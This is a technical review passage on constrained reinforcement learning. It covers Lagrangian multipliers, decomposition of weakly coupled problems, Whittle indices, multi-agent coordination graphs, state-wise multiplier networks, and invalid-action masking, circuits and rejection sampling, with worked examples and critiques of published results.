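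The experiments cover four tasks. In Moving, an agent accelerates, turns or brakes to reach a target while avoiding hazards, and Sliding adds inertia. HardMove has 16 on-off patterns of four actuators. Parking has three manoeuvres, each with an adjustable distance. Two of the three baselines, HPPO-Lag and PDQN-Rco, use multipliers. HPPO-Lag is a hybrid version of PPO, and PDQN-Rco picks the mode by its estimated value. The third baseline, CHPO, minimises cost whenever its estimated cost exceeds the limit and maximises reward otherwise, so it needs no multiplier.

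Each method trained for 320,000 steps with three seeds at limits of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The first four rows of the table show the average final reward at a limit of 1.0, with the average cost in brackets.

| | H-CVPO | CHPO | HPPO-Lag | PDQN-Rco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 2.07 (0.85) | −0.04 (0.98) | −0.69 (1.30) | −0.72 (0.12) |
| Sliding | 1.08 (0.67) | −0.63 (3.79) | −0.67 (0.61) | −0.95 (0.49) |
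| HardMove | 2.05 (0.42) | −0.33 (10.58) | 0.34 (1.17) | −0.73 (2.25) |
| Parking | 23.26 (1.06) | 7.45 (91.98) | −23.78 (0.15) | 0.37 (0.19) |
| Limit met, all 12 settings | 10 | 2 | 9 | 4 |

H-CVPO also had the highest average reward in all 12 settings. However, the baselines' rewards were mostly negative, which suggests that they had hardly learned the tasks. If so, their low costs are weak evidence of constraint control. The short training budget may partly explain their poor rewards, since HPPO-Lag builds on PPO and is therefore on-policy, while H-CVPO reuses stored steps. Yan extended training to 960,000 steps only for H-CVPO and CHPO.

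Even then, CHPO's costs in Parking and HardMove remained well above the limit for all four ways of dividing its updates between cost and reward. Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2025), by contrast, claim in *CHPO* that the algorithm converges to the optimal solution while satisfying the constraints. In Parking, CHPO's results were identical at all three limits, as expected if the estimated cost always stayed above 2.0 and the algorithm only minimised cost.

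H-CVPO's results varied between seeds and between checkpoints. In Parking at a limit of 1.0, the reward had a standard deviation of 26.94, which is consistent with two successful runs and one failure. In Sliding at the same limit, the final policies had an average cost of 0.67, but the average over the last five checkpoints was 3.21.

Removing one part of H-CVPO at a time gives clearer evidence about why it works. Without the cost term in the target, H-CVPO exceeded the cost limit in 10 of the 12 settings instead of two, and its cost in Parking at a limit of 1.0 rose from 1.06 to 51.39. The separate KL limits made no such difference. With a single joint KL limit of the same total size, H-CVPO met the cost limit in 11 settings, one more than with separate limits, and its reward in Parking at a limit of 1.0 rose from 23.26 to 38.81. Removing the test for bad targets left the reported results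 for Moving, Sliding and HardMove unchanged, so the test probably never rejected a target there. In Parking at a limit of 2.0, removing the test lowered the reward from 35.92 to 23.31 and the cost from 1.23 to 0.97.

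## Splitting a combinatorial choice with multipliers

The previous sections used a multiplier to control how much of a resource an agent uses, but a multiplier can also split one large choice into many small ones. If the parts of an action affect each other only through a linking constraint, such as a shared budget, the agent can penalize every part's resource use at the same rate, set by the multiplier, and then choose each part separately. This technique, called Lagrangian decomposition, can save a lot of computation, but the separate choices may together exceed the budget.

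### Two projects and one budget

Suppose a firm can fund two projects that cost 2 each. The first is worth 10 and the second 9, and the budget is 3. If x_1 and x_2 equal 1 for a funded project and 0 otherwise, the Lagrangian is

10x_1 + 9x_2 − λ(2x_1 + 2x_2 − 3) = (10 − 2λ)x_1 + (9 − 2λ)x_2 + 3λ.

Each of the first two terms on the right involves only one project. For a given λ, the firm can therefore decide on each project without considering the other, and it funds a project whose value exceeds 2λ. The dual function is

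D(λ) = max(0, 10 − 2λ) + max(0, 9 − 2λ) + 3λ.

| λ | Funded projects | Cost | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 4 | 19 |
| 4 | Both | 4 | 15 |
| 4.5 | The first, while the second ties | 2 or 4 | 14.5 |
| 4.8 | The first | 2 | 14.8 |
| 6 | Neither | 0 | 18 |

The minimum is 14.5, at λ = 4.5. But the budget covers only one project, so the best whole-number plan earns 10 and the duality gap is 4.5. A firm that always funds the first project and tosses a coin to decide on the second earns 14.5 on average, at an average cost of 3. It spends 4 half the time, though, so it can't use this plan if the budget must hold every time.

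The gap matters less when there are many projects. With a single budget, the best randomised plan needs to randomise over at most one project. Dropping that project leaves a plan that fits the budget, so the gap is at most the value of one project. With 100 projects of each kind and a budget of 301, the best whole-number plan earns 1,450 and the dual value is 1,454.5. The gap is still 4.5, but that is only 0.3%.

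### Pricing a budget at every step

The same separation works for decisions that unfold over time. El Shar and Jiang (2023), in *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks*, study weakly coupled Markov decision processes, which consist of N subproblems that share nothing except a limit on their actions and possibly some outside conditions. Each subproblem i has its own state s_i, action a_i, reward r_i and resource use c_i, and its next state depends only on its own state and action. At every step the actions must satisfy

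Σ_i c_i(s_i, a_i) ≤ b.

The maintenance crew faces such a problem if its machines wear independently and b is the number of working hours in a week.

The relaxed problem removes this limit and charges λ for each unit of resource instead. Its action values satisfy

Q^λ(s, a) = Σ_i r_i(s_i, a_i) + λ(b − Σ_i c_i(s_i, a_i)) + γ E[max over a′ of Q^λ(s′, a′)],

where a′ may be any joint action, including those that exceed b. These values split into

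Q^λ(s, a) = λb / (1 − γ) + Σ_i Q_i^λ(s_i, a_i),

and each term in the sum solves a small problem of its own:

Q_i^λ(s_i, a_i) = r_i(s_i, a_i) − λc_i(s_i, a_i) + γ E[max over a_i′ of Q_i^λ(s_i′, a_i′)].

To see why, suppose next week's values already have this form. Nothing links the actions any more, so the maximum of the sum is the sum of the separate maxima. The expectation of each maximum depends only on that subproblem's state and action, because the subproblems change independently. So this week's values are also a sum of separate terms. Value iteration repeats this calculation from a starting guess of zero, so its values keep this form at every step.

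As with weak duality, the relaxed values are upper bounds. If Q* is the best value achievable within the budget, then Q*(s, a) ≤ Q^λ(s, a) for every permitted action and every λ ≥ 0. This holds because the added term λ(b − Σ_i c_i) is at least zero for any action within the budget, and the relaxed problem allows more actions at every later step. If b depends on outside conditions w, such as the price of electricity, then B(w) = b(w) + γ E[B(w′)] replaces b / (1 − γ).

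For the crew's ten machines, the decomposition replaces the joint table of about 10^13 entries with ten tables of 20 entries (five conditions times four options) for each value of λ.

A constant λ applies the same penalty rate every week. The discounted penalties sum to λ(J_c(π) − b / (1 − γ)), so the relaxation is the Lagrangian of an ordinary constrained process with d = b / (1 − γ). That process has no duality gap over randomised policies, so the lowest upper bound is the best reward a crew could achieve if it had to meet its weekly budget only on average. Such a crew could save hours in quiet weeks and use them in busy ones. The gap between this bound and the true optimum is the reward lost by requiring the crew to meet the budget every week.

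### Restless bandits and the Whittle index

Research on weakly coupled problems began with Peter Whittle's 1988 paper on restless bandits. In these problems, each subproblem, called an arm, has two actions, active and passive, and only K arms may be active at each step. They are called "restless" because passive arms keep changing too. Meshram and Kaza (2025), in *Lagrangian Relaxation for Multi-Action Partially Observable Restless Bandits*, note that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-hard problems such as the knapsack.

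Whittle's heuristic gives each arm an index, the value of λ at which the active and passive actions have equal value in the arm's current state. The decision maker then activates the K arms with the highest indices.

Suppose two machines have broken down and the crew can repair one a week. A repaired machine works from the following week until it breaks again. Machine A earns 10 a week and breaks with probability 10% each week, while B earns 20 and breaks with probability 50%. A machine's index is the repair price at which repairing it and waiting are equally good. At that price a broken machine is worth nothing, so a working one is worth its weekly earnings divided by 1 − γ(1 − f), where f is its probability of breaking. With γ = 0.9, this is 10 / 0.19 ≈ 52.6 for A and 20 / 0.55 ≈ 36.4 for B. A repaired machine starts earning a week later, so the indices are 0.9 times these values, about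 47 and 33. The crew repairs A first because its index is higher, even though B earns twice as much while it runs.

An arm has a well-defined index only if, once λ is high enough to make the active action unattractive in a state, raising λ further never makes it attractive there again. This condition is called indexability. Whittle conjectured that if the arms are indexable, his policy becomes optimal as the number of arms grows. El Shar and Jiang write that Weber and Weiss later showed a further technical condition is necessary, and that both conditions are difficult to verify.

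Meshram and Kaza extend the decomposition to arms with several actions and hidden states. Their main example is a health programme that chooses how intensively to follow up each patient, and they also mention machine replacement. Each subproblem depends on a belief, meaning the probabilities of the possible states given past observations. The upper bound still holds, but even a single arm is hard to solve because its beliefs form a continuum. They approximate its value either by calculating it at selected beliefs or by simulating a simple policy. The simple policy's value cannot exceed the optimal value, so a total based on simulation may fall below the true optimum and no longer be an upper bound. The multiplier update printed in the paper adds the slope of the bound, but minimising the bound requires subtracting it. In the two-project example, the printed update would drive λ to 0.

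### Maintenance under a weekly budget

A single multiplier is still enough when each machine has four options, although a single index is not. In the table below, "value" includes later benefits. A higher multiplier would also penalize later work more, but the table holds the values fixed for simplicity.

| Option | Hours | Value | Value less price, λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
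| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Repair | 3 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Replace | 8 | 20 | 12 | 4 | −12 |

The crew replaces this machine at λ = 1, repairs it at λ = 2 and only inspects it at λ = 4. Each of the other machines has its own table, but λ is the same for all machines.

The ten separate choices may still add up to 43 hours in a 40-hour week. The crew can then choose the combination with the highest total Σ_i Q_i^λ that fits within 40 hours. To find it, they can go through the machines one at a time and record the best total for each number of hours used, which takes about 1,600 comparisons. This guarantees that every week's plan fits, but the plan may not be the best one, because the values are calculated as if later weeks could exceed the limit for a penalty. El Shar and Jiang note that policies derived directly from the relaxation are not optimal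 in general.

When the budget covers the whole life of the factory, adding the money spent so far to the state, as Andriotis and Papakonstantinou do, can enforce it in every run. But spending on one machine then changes the best decision for all the others, so the problem no longer splits into one per machine. A fixed price on spending keeps the machines separate but meets the budget only on average. The split also fails when machines affect each other, for instance if two repairs can share the cost of a shutdown.

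### Guiding a network with subproblem values

El Shar and Jiang use the upper bound to help train a larger network, but do not use the subproblems to choose actions. Their weakly coupled deep Q-network (WCDQN) extends the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns action values by moving its prediction for each recorded step towards y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

The agent tries an action that fits the limit and records what happens. It then splits this record into N smaller ones, one per subproblem. A second network learns Q_i^λ for all subproblems, with λ as an input that takes 1,001 values from 0 to 10. For any joint action, the algorithm adds up the subproblem values, includes the term for the budget and keeps the lowest total over λ as its upper bound. The main network minimises

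(y − Q)² + 10 max(0, Q − y_U)²,

where y_U is the target calculated from the upper bound instead of the network's own predictions. If the network predicts 60 while y = 58 and y_U = 50, the ordinary error contributes 4 to the loss and the bound contributes 1,000.

The subproblems learn quickly because each has only a few state-action pairs, which recur across many joint combinations. El Shar and Jiang give an example with three subproblems, each with three states and two actions, which makes 216 joint state-action pairs. Six well-chosen joint pairs cover every state-action pair in each subproblem, which is enough to estimate bounds for all 216.

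The main network chooses only among actions that satisfy the constraint, so a poor λ never makes it violate the constraint. A duality gap does not make the final values wrong, because the true values never exceed the bound. El Shar and Jiang prove that the tabular version, weakly coupled Q-learning (WCQL), converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof does not cover neural networks. Early in training, the estimated bound may be too low and push down correct values. Even an exact bound can correct only values that are too high.

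WCQL was tested on a charging station for electric cars. The station can charge at most one, two or three cars at a time, depending on the price of electricity, and it incurs a penalty for cars that leave without a full charge. The table compares WCQL's cumulative reward with that of ordinary Q-learning.

| Charging spots | Q-learning | WCQL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.39 | 5.35 | −0.7% |
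| 3 | 6.70 | 7.14 | +6.6% |
| 4 | 5.20 | 6.28 | +20.8% |
| 5 | 3.26 | 4.66 | +42.9% |

WCQL's advantage grew with the number of spots, as the theory suggests, but its reward fell with more than three spots. Some of this drop may be unavoidable because the station's capacity did not grow with the number of cars. With three spots, a simpler method that acts directly on the subproblem values came close to WCQL by the end of training, although its results varied more early on.

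Over five runs per method, WCDQN earned a higher average reward than DQN and two variants on two larger tasks, allocating production among ten products and matching online advertisements to six advertisers. El Shar and Jiang describe the production task as having 3^10 = 59,049 actions, but its limit of three resource units allows only 286 of them, and the advertising task has only six actions. The main network still has to compare the permitted actions, so these results do not show that WCDQN can handle action sets too large to list.

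### Pricing computation in a recommender system

A large online service makes so many small choices that the whole-number gap almost disappears. *MaRCA* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from the retailer JD.com, describes a system that an e-commerce platform has used for its advertising since November 2024. Each ad request passes through several stages that collect candidates and rank them with models that use progressively more computation. For every request, the system decides which sources to search, which modules to run and how many candidates to keep.

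All requests in a batch share one computation budget. If Q(s, a) is the expected revenue from a combination of settings and C(s, a) is its computing cost, the system picks for each request

the a that maximises Q(s, a) − λC(s, a).

Suppose one combination is expected to earn 5 and uses 1 unit of a limited resource, while a more thorough one is expected to earn 6 and uses 3. The thorough one is better when λ is below 0.5, so a higher λ at busy times limits it to requests where it adds more revenue. If revenues and resource use are known, the best randomised plan for a batch needs to randomise for at most one request. Giving that request the option that uses less loses at most the difference in revenue between its two options, which is negligible in a batch of millions.

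The harder problem is estimating Q and C and keeping λ up to date. MaRCA treats the stages as cooperating agents and trains them jointly to predict revenue, because the candidates chosen early limit the revenue possible at later stages. Automated load tests provide the estimates of C. Earlier systems found λ by binary search or adjusted it by feedback, including PID control, so they reacted only after traffic had changed. MaRCA forecasts traffic and adjusts λ in advance.

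Jiang and colleagues report that advertising revenue rose by 16.67% in a four-week randomised comparison, without additional computation. This figure comes from the system's developers, and it reflects the revenue model, cost estimates and forecasts as well as the pricing rule. Still, it is evidence from a working system, whereas most of the methods covered so far have been tested only in simulation.

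### When costs depend on pairs of agents

Prices separate a team completely only if each agent's reward and cost depend on its own state and action. A collision always involves two agents. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore split the problem into pairs. Their method, CG-CMARL, learns a reward value Q_r and a cost value Q_c for each pair of agents i and k, and looks for the joint action that maximises

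Σ over pairs of [Q_r(s_i, s_k, a_i, a_k) − λQ_c(s_i, s_k, a_i, a_k)].

All pairs use the same network, which has two outputs, so a larger team does not need more networks. With 25 actions per agent, ten agents have about 9.5 × 10^13 joint actions, but each of the 45 pairs has only 625 joint actions.

The pairs overlap, so the agents cannot simply take the best action for each pair. They use Max-Sum, an algorithm in which each pair sends both of its members a list of numbers. The entry for action a_i is

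max over a_k of [Q_r − λQ_c + what agent k's other pairs report about a_k].

Suppose robot B forms one pair with A and another with C. The pair with A can achieve 5 if B goes left and 4 if B goes right, while the pair with C can achieve 1 for left and 6 for right. B adds the values for each direction, gets 6 for left and 10 for right, and goes right, although the pair with A could achieve more if B went left.

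Max-Sum is guaranteed to find the best joint action when the links between agents form no loops. If every agent is paired with every other, loops form once there are three agents, and the guarantee no longer holds. In that case, CG-CMARL runs ten rounds of message passing and averages each new message with the previous one to reduce oscillation. This takes about 280,000 operations per step for ten agents.

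During training, the agents adjust λ according to their collisions. Afterwards, the designer sets λ by hand and can try many values without retraining. In an example from the paper, one action has a reward value of 10 and a cost value of 5, and the other has values of 9 and 1. The agent prefers the first when λ is below 0.25 and the second when λ is above 0.25.

This flexibility relies on an approximation. For each pair, Q_r and Q_c estimate future reward and cost as if the agents will maximise reward from the next step on, when in fact they will keep taking λ into account. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues argue that this makes the agents more cautious, because it overestimates future costs. But decisions depend on differences in cost, and these can be wrong in either direction. Suppose two routes have equal reward values. On the first, reward-maximising agents would collide once, but a detour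 that lowers reward by 0.1 avoids the collision. On the second, they collide with probability 0.8 whatever they do. The cost values are 1 and 0.8, so the agents take the second route, although the first would have been safe. Policies that take λ as an input avoid this mismatch. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues describe such a version of CG-CMARL but do not test it.

### Gaps in the convergence argument

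Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove that the two value functions converge. They also claim that λ converges to its optimal value and that the resulting policy is optimal. This claim relies on the zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues, but the paper only allows policies in which each agent chooses independently, and Chen and colleagues proved that this restriction can create a gap. The earlier two-component example is also a counterexample here if the process ends after the single decision, because it then satisfies the paper's assumptions about transitions, rewards and strict feasibility.

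The agents do not follow such independent policies anyway, because Max-Sum lets each agent's action depend on the others' states. Apart from exploration noise, Max-Sum produces one definite joint action, so ties would remain a problem even with the right λ. The proof also treats the measured number of collisions as the slope of the dual function. This is correct only if the agents maximise the Lagrangian at the current λ, which the approximate values do not ensure. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their guarantees do not strictly apply to the policy the agents execute.

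The experiments break two further assumptions. First, the collision limit is zero, and no policy can be strictly below it because the number of collisions cannot be negative. The training multiplier therefore never falls, and it rises after every episode with a collision until it reaches its upper bound. Second, the theory requires the reward to be a sum over pairs, but how well a team covers a set of targets depends on where all its members are. The paper treats this discrepancy as part of a structural error β. With γ = 0.99, the paper's bound on the lost value contains 20,000 times the sum of β and the error from Max-Sum. The paper reports no measurement of either error.

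### Tests with 3 to 10 agents

In the test environment, Simple Spread, N agents move around a square and try to cover N landmarks without colliding. Coverage is the share of landmarks with an agent nearby at the end of an episode. The table shows average coverage over two seeds, with the average number of overlapping pairs per step in brackets. Deep Coordination Graphs (DCG) also learns values for pairs but has no separate cost. For DCG and MAPPO-Lagrangian, the table shows results from the setting with the highest coverage.

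| Agents | CG-CMARL, λ = 0 | CG-CMARL, λ = 1 | DCG | MAPPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47.6% (0.0055) | 17.5% (0.0034) | 24.2% (0.0322) | 10.5% (0.0185) |
| 4 | 37.5% (0.0243) | 26.8% (0.0103) | 24.7% (0.0858) | 11.2% (0.0139) |
| 6 | 33.3% (0.0413) | 28.7% (0.0289) | 24.2% (0.1425) | 7.4% (0.0310) |
| 10 | 27.1% (0.1223) | 21.8% (0.0534) | 22.4% (0.2272) | 12.6% (0.0247) |

CG-CMARL did better than DCG on both measures at every team size, even with λ = 0, where the cost values are not used to choose actions. Much of its advantage must therefore come from something else, perhaps how it credits each agent for coverage or the more cautious behaviour it learned from during training. The multiplier was more useful in large teams. With ten agents, raising λ from 0 to 1 more than halved the collisions and reduced coverage by about a fifth. With three agents, the same change cut collisions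 by 38% but coverage by 63%.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues claim that CG-CMARL dominates every baseline at every team size, but their averages support this for three and four agents and not for ten. With ten agents, MAPPO-Lagrangian had fewer collisions and slightly higher coverage than CG-CMARL at λ = 2, which had 0.0343 collisions and 12.2% coverage. One MAPPO setting without a multiplier reached 17.4% coverage with 0.0387 collisions, and CG-CMARL did not match it on both measures at any tested λ. These comparisons are uncertain. MAPPO-Lagrangian's coverage had a standard deviation of 12.3 percentage points across two seeds, so one run covered about 21% of the landmarks and the other about 4%.

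The paper's text also reports 70–82% coverage for three agents, but coverage in its results table peaks at 47.6%. It states that the collision measure is the same as the training cost, but the two differ. The training cost penalises any two agents closer than 0.2, while the collision measure counts only overlaps, which for ten agents means distances below about 0.1. At λ = 1, the probability that a given pair overlaps stayed between 0.11% and 0.19% at all four team sizes, though the larger teams also had smaller agents. No value of λ met the limit of zero collisions. Even at λ = 10, where coverage was between 0.5% and 7.3%, agents collided at every team size.

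## Constraints that every single action must satisfy

In the last section's tests, raising the multiplier made collisions rarer but never eliminated them. Many rules for schedules, assignments and routes are per-step constraints that allow no exceptions. For example, a delivery route must always be connected. Penalizing the average number of violations does not enforce such rules.

Suppose the crew looks after two machines and must never take both out of service in the same week. It can spend at most 3 a week on average.

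| Plan for the week | Reward | Spending | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair neither | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Repair machine 1 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Repair machine 2 | 7 | 2 | Yes |
| Repair both | 17 | 6 | No |

With a multiplier on spending alone, the optimum is λ = 2.5, where repairing machine 2 ties with repairing both. The best policy repairs machine 2 in 75% of weeks and both machines in 25%. On average it earns 9.5 and spends exactly 3, but it breaks the rule in a quarter of the weeks, much as the firm with two projects overspent half the time.

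The designer could add a second multiplier that penalizes every week with both machines out, and set the limit on such weeks to zero. The penalty has to exceed whatever the crew gains by breaking the rule, and that gain differs from state to state, so a single penalty must exceed the largest gain in any state. A softmax policy also gives every action some probability, however high the penalty. If training reduces the probability of a violation to 0.1% a week, the crew still has a 41% chance of at least one violation in ten years.

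### Too many multipliers

Giving each state its own multiplier would let the penalty vary from state to state. But ten machines that can each be in five conditions have 5^10 states, so a single constraint would need almost 10 million multipliers, and training would update each one only when its state came up. Ling, Schuler and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Compilation for Constrained Combinatorial Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an earlier attempt that attached multipliers to state-action pairs. They consider it intractable for large problems and say it cannot guarantee zero violations.

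A single rule may also need many inequalities. For example, the standard way to require that a route through 20 stops forms one loop instead of several uses an inequality for nearly every subset of stops. That is about a million, each with its own multiplier in every state.

### A network that outputs a multiplier for each state

A neural network can replace the table of multipliers. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, require V_c^π(s) ≤ d for every starting state s from which some policy can achieve it. The Lagrangian becomes

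E[V_r^π(s) − λ_w(s)(V_c^π(s) − d)],

averaged over starting states, where w denotes the parameters of the multiplier network. The policy maximises this expression, while the network's parameters move by

w ← w + η E[(V_c^π(s) − d) ∇_w λ_w(s)].

The resulting multipliers also indicate which states are dangerous. In theory, λ(s) is zero where the policy stays strictly within the limit, finite where the limit restricts the policy, and grows without bound where no policy can meet the limit. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a car that can brake at no more than 5 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 40 metres to stop, so if an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, a collision is inevitable and the multiplier for that state keeps rising. In practice, they treat any multiplier above a chosen threshold as infinite.

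This constraint is stricter than a limit on the average cost over all starting states. But V_c^π(s) is still an average over the runs that start from s, so some runs can exceed the limit unless costs are never negative and d = 0.

Ma and colleagues report fewer violations and higher rewards than earlier methods. They also state a theorem that the best reward under state-wise constraints is at least as high as under one average constraint. But they have another theorem that when every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the state-wise constraints also meets the average one. In that case the state-wise constraints cannot allow a higher best reward, so both theorems can hold only if the two best rewards are equal. Any reward advantage in the tests must therefore come from how the methods train.

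### Why errors spread between neighbouring states

A network shares its parameters among states, so correcting the multiplier in one state changes it in others. For example, a network with a single parameter w might output λ(x) = wx. State x = 1 needs no correction, and state x = 2 exceeds its limit by 0.5. With η = 1, separate multipliers would change by 0 and 0.5. The gradient step instead raises w by 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the multipliers rise by 1 and 2. The unsafe state gets four times the intended correction, and the safe state gets a penalty it should not have.

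In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that such errors make the usual oscillations worse. The network may penalise safe states because they are close to hazards. Once the policy learns to avoid a hazard, the training data contain fewer examples of it, and the network may lose a penalty that is still needed.

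Their method, ALaM, adds the quadratic penalty of the augmented Lagrangian in every state, so the policy responds to a violation before the network has adjusted. It also replaces the gradient step with regression. For each sampled state, the algorithm computes the multiplier that a separate update would have produced,

λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρ(V_c^π(s) − d)),

where ρ is the strength of the penalty, and then fits the network to these targets. In the one-parameter example with ρ = 1, the best fit raises the two multipliers by 0.2 and 0.4, because the safe state now has a target too. A more flexible network could match both targets exactly. Unless a target is cut off at zero, the first regression step has the same direction as the old gradient step, so the benefit depends on taking several steps towards the same targets. The published algorithm takes five per update, and updates the multipliers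 only once every 200 policy steps.

Zhang and colleagues combined ALaM with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm with an entropy bonus, and tested it on eight simulated-robot tasks with five seeds each. It had the best overall balance of return and cost among the eight methods compared. The multiplier network of Ma and colleagues oscillated strongly, while PID control and an earlier augmented Lagrangian method were steadier but often had lower returns. When Zhang and colleagues replaced regression with the old gradient step but kept the quadratic penalty, some of the oscillation came back.

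Maps of the learned multipliers were also plausible. When a robot moved faster, the multipliers rose around obstacles, where it needed more room to brake. The older network labelled almost the whole area as dangerous at high speed.

This evidence does not extend to discrete actions, because all eight tasks have continuous controls and the convergence proof assumes a convex set of actions. The proof also assumes that the reward is concave in the policy and the cost is convex in it. The experiments relax the limit on discounted future violations from 0 to 0.1, which permits roughly a 10% chance of a violation at the next step.

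### Masking invalid actions

When the rules are known, the policy can exclude invalid actions before it chooses. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) analyses the usual technique, which replaces the score of every invalid action with a large negative number such as −10^8, so that the softmax gives those actions practically zero probability.

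Masking also changes the gradient. Suppose four actions have equal scores, the agent samples the first one and the return is 1. Without a mask, the score-function gradient is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). If the third action is invalid and masked, the other three each have probability 1/3 and the gradient becomes (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so the invalid action's score no longer changes.

In any state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. Huang and Ontañón use this to prove that the new gradient is the ordinary policy gradient of the masked policy. The proof does not depend on what the reward measures, so it also applies to r − λc. But an implementation must use the masked probabilities for both sampling and the gradient.

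They tested masking in a simple strategy game in which an agent harvests resources. Each action has eight components, one of which selects a unit by its position on the map. Most positions contain no unit that the agent can command, and the share of such positions grows with the size of the map. They compared masking with a fixed penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action, which amounts to a fixed multiplier. The table shows the average return over four seeds.

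| Map | Chance that a random position is valid | Best fixed penalty | Masking | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.0% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the three larger maps, none of the penalties led to useful behaviour. A penalty of 1 failed even on the smallest map, where the agent learned to avoid invalid actions but harvested nothing. With masking, the agent solved the largest map after 18% of the training steps. It needed 49% of the steps when actions were sampled from the masked policy but the gradient was computed from the unmasked one.

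The last column shows that the agent had not learned the rules itself. Without the mask, it chose an invalid position about 150 times per episode on the largest map, in episodes of at most 200 steps. The mask therefore has to stay in place at deployment.

A mask requires a list of the valid actions in every state, which is impractical when there are millions of joint actions. An autoregressive policy can instead mask one component at a time. For example, if at most three of ten machines may be out of service, the policy can mask repair and replacement for the remaining machines once it has chosen three to repair or replace.

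Other rules require the policy to look ahead. Suppose it assigns 32 ambulances, one station at a time, and at least 10 must go to the north. If it starts with the southern stations, it can assign them at most 22, even if they have room for more.

### Compiling the rules into a circuit

Ling and colleagues do this look-ahead before training begins. They write an action as a set of true-or-false variables and the rules as logical formulas. A compiler then turns the formulas into a circuit called a sentential decision diagram, in which every complete path corresponds to a valid action. The policy network outputs a probability for each branch, and the agent samples an action by following branches from the top.

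The paper's small example could describe placing one ambulance at one of four stations. The circuit skips station 1 with probability 0.7, skips station 2 with probability 0.2 and then picks station 3 over station 4 with probability 0.4. The ambulance therefore goes to station 3 with probability 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.056. Once a branch has placed the ambulance, no later branch can place it again.

A circuit can be far smaller than the set of actions it describes. By Ling and colleagues' formula, a circuit for an upper limit of 32 ambulances across 25 stations has 25,343 decision nodes, while there are about 4 × 10^15 ways to allocate all 32. Standard compilers produced extremely large circuits for these rules, so they had to design their own construction. They build a circuit for each rule and multiply the circuits together, so each added rule can increase the size.

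The experiments compared the circuit policy with two methods that first choose a continuous allocation, then solve an optimisation problem at every step to move it to a permitted one. One method rounds the solution to whole numbers, and it violated the constraints in all six versions of the ambulance task. The other, NFWPO, solves the whole-number problem directly. It had no violations in testing but took about 40 hours to train in the hardest cases. The circuit policy also had no violations and took about 8 hours. Its returns were close to the rounding method's and better than NFWPO's. In a bike-sharing task with simpler constraints, all three methods avoided violations and the circuit policy had the highest returns.

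A circuit policy can still leave a duality gap. When different partial choices lead to the same node, the policy uses the same branch probabilities from there on, so it cannot coordinate later choices with earlier ones beyond what the rules require. In the earlier two-component example, every combination is permitted, so the circuit would choose the components independently and earn 0.086 instead of 0.5.

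### Generating actions and rejecting the invalid ones

Some constraints have no compact formula, but a program can check whether a given action satisfies them. *Generative Modelling of Stochastic Actions with Arbitrary Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Karunasena et al., 2023) presents a method that needs only such a checker. Its policy is a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes random noise through a series of reversible steps. The highest output for each component of the action determines that component's value. The network produces one action at a time, without scoring every possible action. The exact probability of an action is hard to compute, so the algorithm estimates it by averaging a lower and an upper bound.

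At every step, the agent draws a batch of actions, discards the invalid ones and picks one of the rest at random. If Z(s) is the total probability that the flow π assigns to valid actions, the agent actually follows the policy π′(a | s) = π(a | s)/Z(s). The correct gradient is therefore

∇ ln π′(a | s) = ∇ ln π(a | s) − ∇Z(s)/Z(s).

When Chen and colleagues left out the second term, the share of valid actions in the batch fell rapidly, and training could crash because no valid actions remained. But they estimate this term incorrectly. The average of ∇ ln π over the valid draws already estimates ∇Z/Z, and the published algorithm divides it by the valid share again. If half the draws are valid, the correction is twice as large as it should be. With exact advantages, this error would only add noise, because a policy's advantages average to zero in every state.

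Chen and colleagues tested the method on allocating emergency vehicles in a simulated city, where vehicles may move only to neighbouring districts and must stay close to one another. In the largest version, the method checked 64 actions per step, while masking checked all 1,000 joint actions. In a version with 729 actions, the method needed more training steps than masking but learned about ten times faster in elapsed time. An autoregressive policy with the same rejection step did poorly. They suspect that it chose the first component without regard to the constraints on the rest.

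Rejection works badly when few actions are valid. If the crew draws one of four options at random for each of ten machines, about 17% of plans have at most three machines in repair or replacement, so a batch of 64 almost certainly contains a valid one. But if each of ten jobs goes to one of ten technicians at random, only 0.036% of assignments give every technician exactly one job, and a batch of 64 contains a valid assignment only 2.3% of the time. Training can raise the share of valid actions, but the agent must first find some.

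### How safe-learning algorithms fare on planning problems

The SafeOR-Gym benchmark tests existing algorithms on problems with many rules that apply at every step. Some of its nine environments have hybrid actions, like the generator scheduling task described earlier. In others, the actions are continuous amounts, and whole-number restrictions arise because a task cannot start unless its equipment is free. Ramanujam and colleagues ran eight algorithms on eight test cases, including two versions of a maintenance problem, with a cost limit of 25 per episode.

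| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Training data | Cases within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Multiplier | Latest episodes | 5 of 8 |
| CPO | Constrained update | Latest episodes | 4 of 8 |
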